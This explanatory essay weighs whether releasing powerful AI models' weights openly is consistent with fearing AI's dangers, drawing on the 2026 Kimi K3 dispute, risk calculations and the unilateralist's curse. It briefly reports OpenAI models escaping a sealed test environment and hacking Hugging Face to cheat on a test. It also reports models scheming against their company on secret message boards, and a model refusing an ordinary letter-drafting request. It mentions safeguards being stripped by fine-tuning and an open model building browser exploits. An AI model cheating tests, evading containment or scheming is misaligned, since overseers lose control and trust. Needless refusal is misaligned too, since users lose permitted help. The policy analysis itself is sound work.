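# Whether open-sourcing powerful AI is consistent with worries about its danger

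## What open release of AI means and why it is disputed

Open release of an AI model means putting its weights on the internet for anyone to download. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without asking its maker. For most of the best-known AI systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, the owners instead keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. People have argued for years about whether the most capable models should be released openly, and the debate reached the White House in July 2026.

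### Weights, open weights and open source

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. The result is a file of numbers called weights. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3, and the software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, listed the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is too large for an ordinary laptop's memory, so most people who want to use Kimi K3 without going through Moonshot will rent machines or pay another firm that hosts a copy.

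Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service, either in a chat application or through an interface that lets other programs send requests. The owner can read those requests, refuse some of them and cut a customer off. Some owners also let customers adapt a model through the same interface, without giving them the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code that produced them.

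"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights", though people in this dispute often use it to mean open weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written a definition of open-source AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". A developer who cannot lawfully share some of the data must still describe it.

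Few prominent models meet that standard. Meta releases its Llama models under a restrictive licence and without their training code. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, requires any business with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently in its product. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) cites Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, as an example of a fully open-source model. Because Ai2 also published the training data, researchers could add new facts to it and track what the model memorised and forgot.

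The distinction matters less to someone worried about danger than to a programmer, because a person who wants to misuse a model needs its weights but not its training data.

### What changes when the weights are public

Anyone who downloads the model can run it on private machines, so no question or answer passes through the developer's servers. Both a hospital handling patient records and a criminal might want that privacy. People who download the model can also inspect it, which allows many more people to look for flaws, although Bengio and colleagues caution that nothing guarantees they will find them.

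Anyone who downloads the model can also retrain it. The usual method is fine-tuning, a further, much smaller round of training on chosen examples, which changes the weights slightly. Developers use it to adapt a model to legal drafting, medical notes or a language with few speakers. For example, a model for Southeast Asian languages released in Singapore is built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

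Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. The effects of that training are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so more training on the wrong examples can undo them. The security writer Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites May 2026 work in which researchers quickly and easily removed the safeguards of open-weight models.

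A developer that releases a model openly gives up most of its means of preventing harm. The provider of a closed model can filter what passes between the user and the model, watch for suspicious patterns of use, close accounts, and fix a flaw for every customer at once. An open developer can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer, and the owner of that copy may or may not install a corrected version. The developer can therefore rely only on safety work done before release. One option is to leave harmful material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

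Release is also permanent. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but a determined one can find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. There are plenty of copies. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, puts worldwide downloads of Chinese open-weight language models at more than 10 billion. So the two choices are lopsided. A company that keeps its weights private this year can publish them next year, and a company that has published them has no way back. (Thieves could make the choice for it, since stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones. As of December 2025 there was no publicly confirmed case.)

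### Three different dangers

When people in this dispute call AI dangerous, they may mean misuse, loss of control or concentration of power. These risks are easy to confuse, and publishing a model's weights does not change them all in the same direction.

Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with the help of AI, such as cyberattacks. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users' machines, and anyone who studies the fix in the meantime can work out which flaw it corrects. The research group Epoch AI reports on its page *Open-weight models* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed one click from the victim. This was done as research, but a criminal can download the same model. A decision about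 release depends on the marginal risk, which is the danger that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human interests in ways that people cannot stop. This has not fully happened, but a smaller event in July 2026 suggests how it might begin. Uren recounts that OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had switched off their safeguards to measure what the models could do. These models were closed, so keeping weights private does not always prevent this kind of accident. But it lets the owner shut a model down everywhere, which is no longer possible after an open release.

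Concentration of power means that one or a few companies, governments or people control the most capable AI. In the summer of 2026, the US government and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disagreed about how serious a security flaw in Anthropic's models was. The government imposed export controls that forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The officials may have had good reason. Still, a handful of people in Washington and one company could decide whether anyone could use two of the strongest models in the world. Nobody could have done that to a model already stored on thousands of private machines, so the permanence that makes misuse so hard to stop looks like a protection against concentrated power here.

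### The dispute of July 2026

On July 16 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on July 27. Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that developers who compared models blind on the testing site Arena preferred K3's code for the front end of websites, the part users see, to that of every leading American model. The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, which covered a wider range of tasks, ranked K3 third, slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the narrow gap alarmed people in Washington.

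Trump administration officials had considered restricting Chinese open-weight models before. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access to their models without a licence. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked that plan and others like it. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), published on July 20, describes how Kimi revived the idea. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had objected on July 19, writing that the leading closed laboratories were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and wanted the government to remove their open-source competition.

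Later that week the administration settled on a narrower complaint. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The administration named Anthropic's Fable as the model Moonshot had copied. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Axios noted in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) that the administration was at the same time defending open-weight models in general. On July 23, British and American government testers reported evidence against the alarm: K3 was significantly less capable of carrying out cyberattacks than other frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions of its own.

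The industry responded on July 24 with an open letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, named those two companies as its leaders. Their chief executives, Jensen Huang and Satya Nadella, shared the letter online. Nvidia's copy of the first version (*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026) lists 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. They warned against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". They also admitted that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but did not think this risk justified a prohibition. The letter does not mention China or Moonshot. Shepard pointed out that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales.

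Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, did not sign the letter at first but did so over the weekend. An early count listed 77 firms (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*), and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by August 2. The later version, Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also includes Amazon and SpaceX.

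Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that refused to sign. Some critics took this as proof that the company wanted a ban to protect its business. On July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3 the same day, as promised. The US government could still punish Moonshot or forbid American companies to use the model, but it could no longer keep the model from spreading.

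A second open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on July 28. In it, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei signed this one.

The push for restrictions then weakened somewhat. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that the administration had discussed sanctions and trade bans but backed off for the time being after the industry objected. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for cooperation with AI companies before they release their models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework includes an explicit provision that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Officials were still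 negotiating limits on Chinese models separately.

### Which leading models are open

At the end of 2026, the strongest models on the market are closed and American. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first in November on GDPx, a test of commercially valuable work. It also tested Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which are closed too.

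The leading open-weight models are nearly all Chinese. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 score highest, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 not far below. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that in early December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind.

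Whether AI is open or closed depends more on the model than on the company. OpenAI keeps its best models closed, but it released two smaller open-weight models in August 2025. A closed model can also become open later. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot's own service on October 23, when Willison tried it (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By late November, anyone could download it.

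People who want such models released because they fear the power of a few companies accept that AI is, or soon will be, very powerful. Can they consistently also believe that giving that power to everyone is safe?

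## The charge that open-release advocates contradict themselves

Critics have accused open-release advocates of contradicting themselves since at least December 2015, when Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, which planned to give its work away. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected it to produce AI surpassing human intelligence that would "just be open source and useable by everyone". The blogger Scott Alexander soon replied with a parable about home-made atomic bombs in *Should AI Be Open?*, published on Slate Star Codex. Musk had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. If so, Alexander wrote, it "probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should".

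The same exchange recurred in August 2026. Mark Zuckerberg argued in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the safest way to handle superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, is to give it to everybody. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writing in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, compared this to handing very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth and hoping the good people outshoot the bad.

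Written out in steps, the inconsistency charge goes like this:

1. Control of AI by one company is intolerable only if AI gives great power to whoever controls it.
2. Whatever gives great power to one holder gives it to each of many holders, and some of the many will be malicious or careless.
3. Great power in malicious or careless hands is dangerous.
4. So anyone who finds control by one company intolerable should fear open release too.

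Even if every step of the argument holds, it follows only that the advocate should *fear* release. People can fear two outcomes and choose the one they fear less. Critics usually want the stronger conclusion that the advocate's beliefs cannot all be true.

### Who believes that AI is so powerful

Plenty of people want open models for reasons that have little to do with power, such as the privacy of patient records. In *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma cite a test in which Meta's Llama 3.1 matched leading proprietary models at suggesting diagnoses for difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital. They also want teams in Nairobi or São Paulo to be able to adapt models to local farming and public health, and outside auditors to be able to check models for bias. Someone who wants these things, or just a cheaper model, could think AI poses little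 danger, and the charge of contradiction would not apply to them.

Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, is harder to classify. He calls the risks of capable open models speculative, but he also warns of a "digital feudalism" in which users cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on. These views are compatible, because a company that owned the only bridge into a town could charge what it liked even though the bridge is not a weapon. The software entrepreneur Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues similarly from the history of the internet. He writes that telecom and computing companies had every incentive to close it, and that it stayed open because particular people, such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, designed it so that anyone could build on it. People who argue this way accept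 that AI gives its controller great power, but that power may be only the power to charge and exclude.

Other advocates fear much worse harms. Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that a company with a secret model through which all information passes "can shape what people believe, how people act". Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years. The first step of the charge fully applies to advocates like these.

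Some open-release advocates do seem to contradict themselves. In their June 2026 essay *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez describe a camp that dismisses safety warnings from the large laboratories as fearmongering and also regards consolidated control of AI as the greatest existential risk. These views are compatible if the warnings are about bioweapons and the fear is about monopoly. But a person who calls AI world-changing when discussing Anthropic's power, and a glorified search engine when discussing misuse, is being inconsistent.

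### Votes, money and pathogens

The weak point of the charge is its claim that if a technology gives great power to one party, it would also give great power to each of many parties that had it. "Great power" can mean two things, and the claim is true for only one of them.

Relative advantage is power that comes from having more of something than others do. Votes are the clearest example. A citizen of a small town who had a million votes would run the town, but if every citizen had a million, elections would come out as they do now. Money works similarly, though less exactly. Someone who owned half the money in a country could buy its newspapers and many of its politicians. If everyone's bank balance doubled overnight, prices would rise and some debtors would benefit, but nobody would be closer to controlling the government.

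Destructive capability, the power to do a given amount of damage, does not shrink when others have it too. A vial of a contagious pathogen will kill just as many people if all the neighbours own vials, because owning a vial does not protect them.

Relative advantage and the capacity to do damage change differently as the number of holders grows. If relative advantage is a holder's share of some total, a sole holder has a share of 1, each of N equal holders has 1/N, and the shares always add up to 1. If each holder can do damage *d*, the possible damage rises from *d* with one holder to as much as N × *d* with N holders, and any one of them can do *d* without asking the rest.

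AI offers both relative advantage and destructive capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists these as separate dangers. AI could rupture the balance of power between states, and the spread of AI hackers and virologists could make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Hacking falls between the two, because a tool that finds software flaws is a destructive capability if nobody repairs them, but more like a relative advantage if defenders run it first.

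Zuckerberg's own thought experiments, about lawyers and businesses, are mostly about relative advantage. For biology, he instead wants governments to control physical materials and speed up the approval of cures, and laboratories to keep reducing the biological risks of their models. Wroe argues on Open Forum that if the most dangerous use needs an exemption, the balance of power cannot be very reliable against other threats either. That inference seems too quick, because nobody should expect a balance of power to work against a pathogen, so a consistent advocate ought to treat biology separately. The exemption is difficult in practice, however, because refusals do not survive hostile fine-tuning. A developer who wants it has to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model or not release the model.

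The advocate's two beliefs are consistent, because something can be very dangerous in one person's hands and much less dangerous in everyone's, as a million votes are. The advocate still needs the premise that spreading AI removes more danger than it adds, and the critic needs the premise that enough of AI's power resembles the vial. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, saw early on that one person could hold both fears. She thought people were justifiably afraid of one company controlling human-level AI, but she also took misuse of openly released AI seriously, and she concluded that complete secrecy and complete openness both looked really bad.

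On Slate Star Codex, Alexander strengthened the charge by arguing that the more power people fear an AI would give its owner, the more dangerous it would be to release openly. He considered the kinds of concentrated power that OpenAI's founders might have feared. If they feared a company as dominant as Microsoft once was, competitors and regulators could deal with it, as they had dealt with Microsoft. But if they feared that an AI's owner could defeat the American military before anyone noticed, the AI was far too dangerous to hand to a villain.

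This is a good argument, but it only works for some kinds of takeover. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists ways AI could help someone seize or keep power: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and superhuman strategic advice. Most of these also need data centres, drone factories or access to a nation's communications. One person running the same weights on a rented machine cannot watch a whole population. A model could therefore make tyranny much easier and mass murder only slightly easier, or the other way round.

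### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows what the missing premise has to do. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

Suppose N people hold a released model. In any year, each of them attempts a catastrophe with probability *p*, and an attempt succeeds with probability *s*. The chance that a given holder causes a catastrophe is *ps*, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − *ps*)^N. So the yearly cost of release, measured as the chance of at least one catastrophe, is

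1 − (1 − *ps*)^N.

Let *c* be the yearly probability that a sole controller of AI abuses it catastrophically, and let *r* be the share of that risk that release removes. Release therefore lowers that probability by *rc*.

Take a million holders and give each a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt, so that on average there is one attempt a year. Let *c* be 2% and *r* be 0.8. The gain is 1.6 percentage points a year. The cost depends on how often attempts succeed:

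| Chance that an attempt succeeds (*s*) | Yearly cost of release | Yearly gain from release | Median wait for a catastrophe from misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.6% | about 690 years |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.6% | about 69 years |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.6% | about 7 years |

The two sides are equal when *s* is about 0.016, or one success in roughly 60 attempts. Two people could agree that AI is extremely dangerous, and on every other number here, and still disagree about release without either contradicting themselves, because one expects one attempt in a hundred to succeed and the other expects one in ten. The result is just as sensitive to *r*, which depends partly on who owns the computers that run the models. If release removed only 40% of the risk from a sole controller, the gain would fall to 0.8%, and release would do net harm even at *s* = 0.01.

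The model's treatment of harm has a precedent in work on why astronomers have found no other civilisations. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician Sotos (2017) asked whether biotechnology might be the reason. He supposed that E individuals or groups could each end their civilisation, and that each would do so with probability P in any year. The civilisation then survives *y* years with probability (1 − P)^(E*y*), and its median lifespan is about 0.7/(E × P) years. To estimate how many people might one day have such power, he counted scientists who had published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he gave each of them a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that would end civilisation, and calculated a median lifespan of 3.8 years.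 This is so short partly because he assumed that an attempt never fails, which amounts to setting *s* at 1.

Amodei's fear about biology is largely about N and *p*. He argues that the people who can now make a biological weapon tend to have long training, stable careers and a lot to lose, so they rarely have a motive to do it. An AI that could coach anyone through the work would give disturbed loners the ability too, raising both the number of capable people and their average willingness. Amodei admits that such people may not have the patience for a project that takes months, but he does not want to rely on that because the motive "only has to materialize once".

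### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula treats a million holders as independent, but real attackers are not. Their chances of success may be linked. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a weapon recipe works for everyone who tries it and a 90% chance that it works for nobody. The average success rate is still 10%, but the yearly chance of at least one successful attack falls from 9.5% to about 6.3%, and it can never pass 10% however many people hold the model. Attempts may also come in waves. Amodei remarks that styles of mass murder spread almost like fads. For the same average number of attempts, waves mean more years with no attacks and some years with many.

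Holders also differ in how likely they are to make an attempt. One person who is certain to make an attempt every year adds as much risk as the other million combined. At *s* = 0.01, the risk doubles to about 2%, which is enough to change the conclusion from favouring release to opposing it. In Sotos' version, where attempts never fail, one such person ends civilisation immediately.

The calculation also counts every catastrophe as equally bad. If a company or government that abused its control of AI would do six times as much harm as a successful attack, release would roughly break even at *s* = 0.1. People disagree widely about this ratio. Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex, did not think that Google taking over the world belonged on the same scale as human extinction. Amodei thinks people should probably worry substantially more about AI as a means of seizing power than about lone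 attackers, even though he runs a closed laboratory. The Chinese government worries him more than any company does.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody steals the closed weights and posts them for everyone. The misuse would then happen anyway, so a deliberate release adds only 70% of the harm it otherwise would. But the leak would also break the company's monopoly, so release adds only 70% of the benefit too. Because both shrink by the same proportion, whichever was larger remains larger. The same holds if a comparable open model already exists. Quiet theft by a single government, however, weakens the case for secrecy, because it creates another powerful holder and gives the public nothing.

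A yearly sum also leaves out the fact that a release can't be undone, which is a reason for caution when nobody knows *s*. That reason is weaker than it looks, though, because withholding the weights can also become permanent. Someone who has used AI to seize power is unlikely to give everyone else the weights a year later.

The model leaves out loss of control. The technology newsletter Platformer made the same complaint about Zuckerberg's manifesto, saying it treated AI safety as a matter of who holds power rather than whether anyone can control the systems. Zuckerberg does discuss the problem, but his main answer is that many AIs with different owners will check one another. Amodei doubts this because AI companies use similar training methods and many systems may derive from a few base models, so they could all go wrong in the same way. Copies of one model share its hidden flaws even when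 the people running them have different motives.

### The least cautious person decides

Release can go badly even if nobody is malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take a step that affects all the others. Each estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, it will still happen if just one person overestimates its value enough to act.

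When each of N people has probability *q* of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − (1 − *q*)^N, the same form as the expression for the harm from release above. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, the true value of the step is one standard deviation below zero. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it good, and in a group of four, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

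One historical case that Bostrom and colleagues discuss resembles the dispute over AI quite closely. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* believed this secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They worked out the mechanism and published it, accepting that this might help other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

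In AI, the unilateralist's curse can apply both before and after release. If six laboratories have similar models and five judge release too dangerous, the sixth can still release its own and so decide for everyone. Once the weights are out, anyone who has them can strip the safeguards or let the model run unsupervised, and the most optimistic holder will try things that everyone else would refuse to do. Alexander raised this worry on Slate Star Codex, writing that openness lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace of AI research.

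People who know about the curse can correct for it. In another example from Bostrom and colleagues, a careful member of a group of two should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and a member of a group of four only if it exceeds one full standard deviation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people wrongly assume the curse afflicts any group of agents. The correction might well work for six laboratories that follow each other's research, but a million anonymous downloaders seem unlikely to apply it.

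Another objection is that many people now admire those who acted alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the lone actors who succeeded and forget the ones who did harm. They add that a vote including the wider public might have favored the leak.

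According to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop somebody else from doing something. The complaint is fair, because the curse also works in reverse. When any one party can block an action, too little gets done, and Bostrom and colleagues cite the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Closed AI is exposed to this problem too. For example, the export controls on Fable and Mythos worked like such a veto.

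### The mirror charge

Advocates of release can turn the accusation around. The companies that call AI too dangerous to share are building it as fast as they can and keeping it. In steps:

1. AI is too dangerous to share only if it gives great power to whoever has it.
2. A company that builds such AI and keeps it has that power, and the company may be malicious, careless or unable to control what it has built.
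3. So anyone who calls AI too dangerous to share should also fear building it and keeping it.

Zuckerberg makes both halves of this accusation in his Meta manifesto. He does not understand why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it, and he thinks "the most dangerous scenario" is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He also promised that Meta would "resume" releasing some open models soon, so Meta was not releasing all its models openly either. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes a similar charge against Amodei. His proposed remedies include transparency laws, research into how models work, and progressive taxation. The magazine finds them reasonable, but not what one would expect from a man who thinks that systems able to destabilise civilisation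 may be a year or two away.

Like the original charge, this one does not apply to everyone it is aimed at, such as people who think AI is too dangerous to share and also want nobody to build it. It is also not inconsistent in general to keep a dangerous thing and refuse to share it. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the last known stocks of the smallpox virus, and nobody calls them hypocrites for withholding samples from the public. The comparison is weaker for AI developers who are racing to build more powerful systems, because the two laboratories are not competing to breed a deadlier strain.

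The AI companies therefore need a further premise too. Amodei's is that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He also ranks AI companies fourth among the actors who might use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democratic governments and undemocratic countries with large data centres, and acknowledges that this is awkward to say as the chief executive of one.

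His premise may well be true, but every laboratory can use it, and by acting on it together they help to make it true. Fortune (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as writing that the company's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival will be as responsible as they are. If five laboratories each believe they are the most responsible, at least four of them are wrong. The unilateralist's curse also applies, since the laboratory most optimistic about its own precautions will tend to move first. The New Republic attributes the problem to competition rather than hypocrisy, arguing that a company that stopped would lose its employees to rivals and face lawsuits from its investors. This explains why the companies keep going, but it does not show that their caution makes up for the speed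 they add to the race.

Keeping a model closed does not guarantee control over it either. Platformer refers to revelations that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards.

Asawa and Gonzalez raise the separate problem that the large laboratories know the most about their models' dangers and also stand to gain from rules that keep competitors out. They think it is naive to take the laboratories' policy advice at face value. This conflict of interest is a good reason to have outsiders check the laboratories' warnings, but a warning can be true even if the company that issues it profits. The same caution applies to advice from companies that sell chips to users of open models.

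Amodei's premise is awkward for the closed laboratories in another way, because developers of open models can use it too. Moonshot could say that if it did not publish its weights, somebody else would soon publish something nearly as good. That is at least as plausible as the closed laboratories' own argument for building powerful AI, since the best open model is only about three months behind the closed frontier. The closed laboratories can answer that they can still switch their models off, but this protects people only if a company in the middle of a race would be willing to do so.

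## The case for spreading powerful AI as protection against its dangers

Some advocates of open release agree with the critics about how powerful AI will become, and think everyone should have it for that reason. They expect the AIs of the well-meaning majority to hold the malicious few in check, as long as nobody's AI is far ahead of everyone else's.

Musk and Altman made this argument to Levy in December 2015, in the interview that Slate Star Codex quotes at length. Musk described a choice between many AIs and a small number, and said that "probably many is good". Levy asked whether OpenAI wouldn't be empowering Dr. Evil if he used its work. Musk replied that the founders had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and together they contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably do the same. He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything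 else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

Altman's comparison holds only if some of the many AIs are in the right place, with permission to act, before Dr. Evil's AI does its damage. A majority of good people doesn't ensure that. Most people in any city are honest, but banks still have vaults because honest people seldom arrive in time to stop a theft. Similarly, a well-meaning person's AI can't repair a hospital's computers unless the hospital gives it access.

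### Howard's haves and have-nots

Howard's 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Howard objected that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool is harmless, just as no manufacturer can build a computer that can't be used for blackmail. He thought a company could satisfy such rules only by keeping the full model to itself and letting the public use it through a narrow service.

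The people inside the company would then have far more power than the people outside. They could fine-tune the model, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one, so their lead would grow. Everyone else who cared about power or money would try to get access to it, by theft, bribery or taking a job there. Howard expects a world of "haves" and "have-nots", and he thinks history shows that such large differences in power end in violence or subservience.

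Howard's alternative is to give everyone the full power of AI, as earlier reformers proposed to give everyone education and the vote. Most people, he argues, would use it to create and protect, while governments would regulate harmful uses and secure sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. He also argues that an AI cannot exploit a weak point it cannot identify, so defenders with the same AI should be able to find whatever an attacker could find. But defenders must also fix the weaknesses they find. Howard's own example is a benchtop DNA printer that turns out to be able to make a dangerous pathogen. Securing all such machines would be a big job, as he admits, and an attacker needs only one that nobody has secured yet.

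Howard's list of haves includes large companies and governments, but also organised crime, friends of employees, and anyone who visits the sites where hackers post stolen weights. If that many people get the model, power isn't very concentrated, and if few of them do, secrecy works better than he says. His argument is most convincing between these extremes, where a few governments and gangs have stolen copies and the public has none. This case is realistic, since a spy agency that steals a model has no reason to share it.

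Howard also thought there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 1%. Three years later, Zuckerberg also defended spreading powerful AI as a protection against its dangers, but he expected superintelligence within a few years.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In an essay published through Meta on August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg argues that a balance of power will keep superintelligence safe. If enough people and institutions with competing interests have it, he says, they will check one another as they do in a democracy.

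In his example, a person who had the only superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he thinks, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation. He reasons the same way about hacking. If only one person had superhuman hacking ability, that person could break into almost any system. If everyone had it, people would use it to find and repair flaws, and all systems would become more secure than they are now.

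The lawyer example is a case of relative advantage, but Zuckerberg's plan would not give everyone an equally capable AI lawyer. Meta would offer a free version to billions of people and auction additional computing power to those willing to pay. A tenant using the free version could face a property company that had bought a thousand times as much computing. That gap might still be smaller than today's gap between a tenant with no lawyer and a company with a good firm, because extra computing cannot make a clear contract ambiguous. Extra computing probably remains useful for longer in a contest to find an undiscovered flaw in software.

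Zuckerberg is more careful about hacking than the thought experiment suggests. He says wide access will "definitively" improve security once superintelligence has made most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, he wants AI companies to help the government repair critical infrastructure. He also wants them to give the government checkpoints (copies of models still in training) so that its engineers can start fixing flaws before the public gets the finished model.

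His general answer to misuse is that defenders will have more resources. Police and armies already have more weapons and better information than criminals. With AI they will also have more compute, meaning the processors that run the models, so they will get more intelligence out of the same model, and sometimes they will have better models too. This is plausible, since someone renting a few machines can't outspend a government. It is less reassuring when an attack is cheap, like the roughly $1,000 attacks on Firefox.

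Zuckerberg also rejects the main alternative, taking enough time to build a single superintelligence that is good to everyone. People want conflicting things, he argues, so any single system would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. He mentions a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents because it treated standardised testing as unethical. He wants each agent to share its user's goals instead of those of the company that made it.

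Zuckerberg is right that no system can give everyone what they want, but people with opposed interests still accept the rulings of courts, which can't do that either. A single powerful system might be tolerable if it enforced fair rules between people and left them to choose their own goals. Personal agents need such rules too. When a landlord's agent and a tenant's agent pursue opposite goals, something has to limit what each may do to win. Zuckerberg accepts that there must be "important legal and safety boundaries", so somebody still has to decide, based on their own values, where those boundaries lie.

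He admits that releasing capable models carries risks, but he thinks it is more dangerous for laboratories to keep powerful models to themselves, because this could produce a superintelligence that no other system can check.

Taken literally, this view would rule out some decisions that look sensible. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* reported at the time that OpenAI was delaying a model called Astra, which might have crossed the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. By November, OpenAI was selling a version of it. A delay of a few months while engineers repair flaws is unlikely to give a company absolute power. Zuckerberg's warning applies much better to a laboratory that stops releasing its best models and uses them privately to build better ones.

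### How a few people could take power

Zuckerberg writes that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has not historically led to good results. He does not explain how anyone would use AI to get absolute power, but *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, does.

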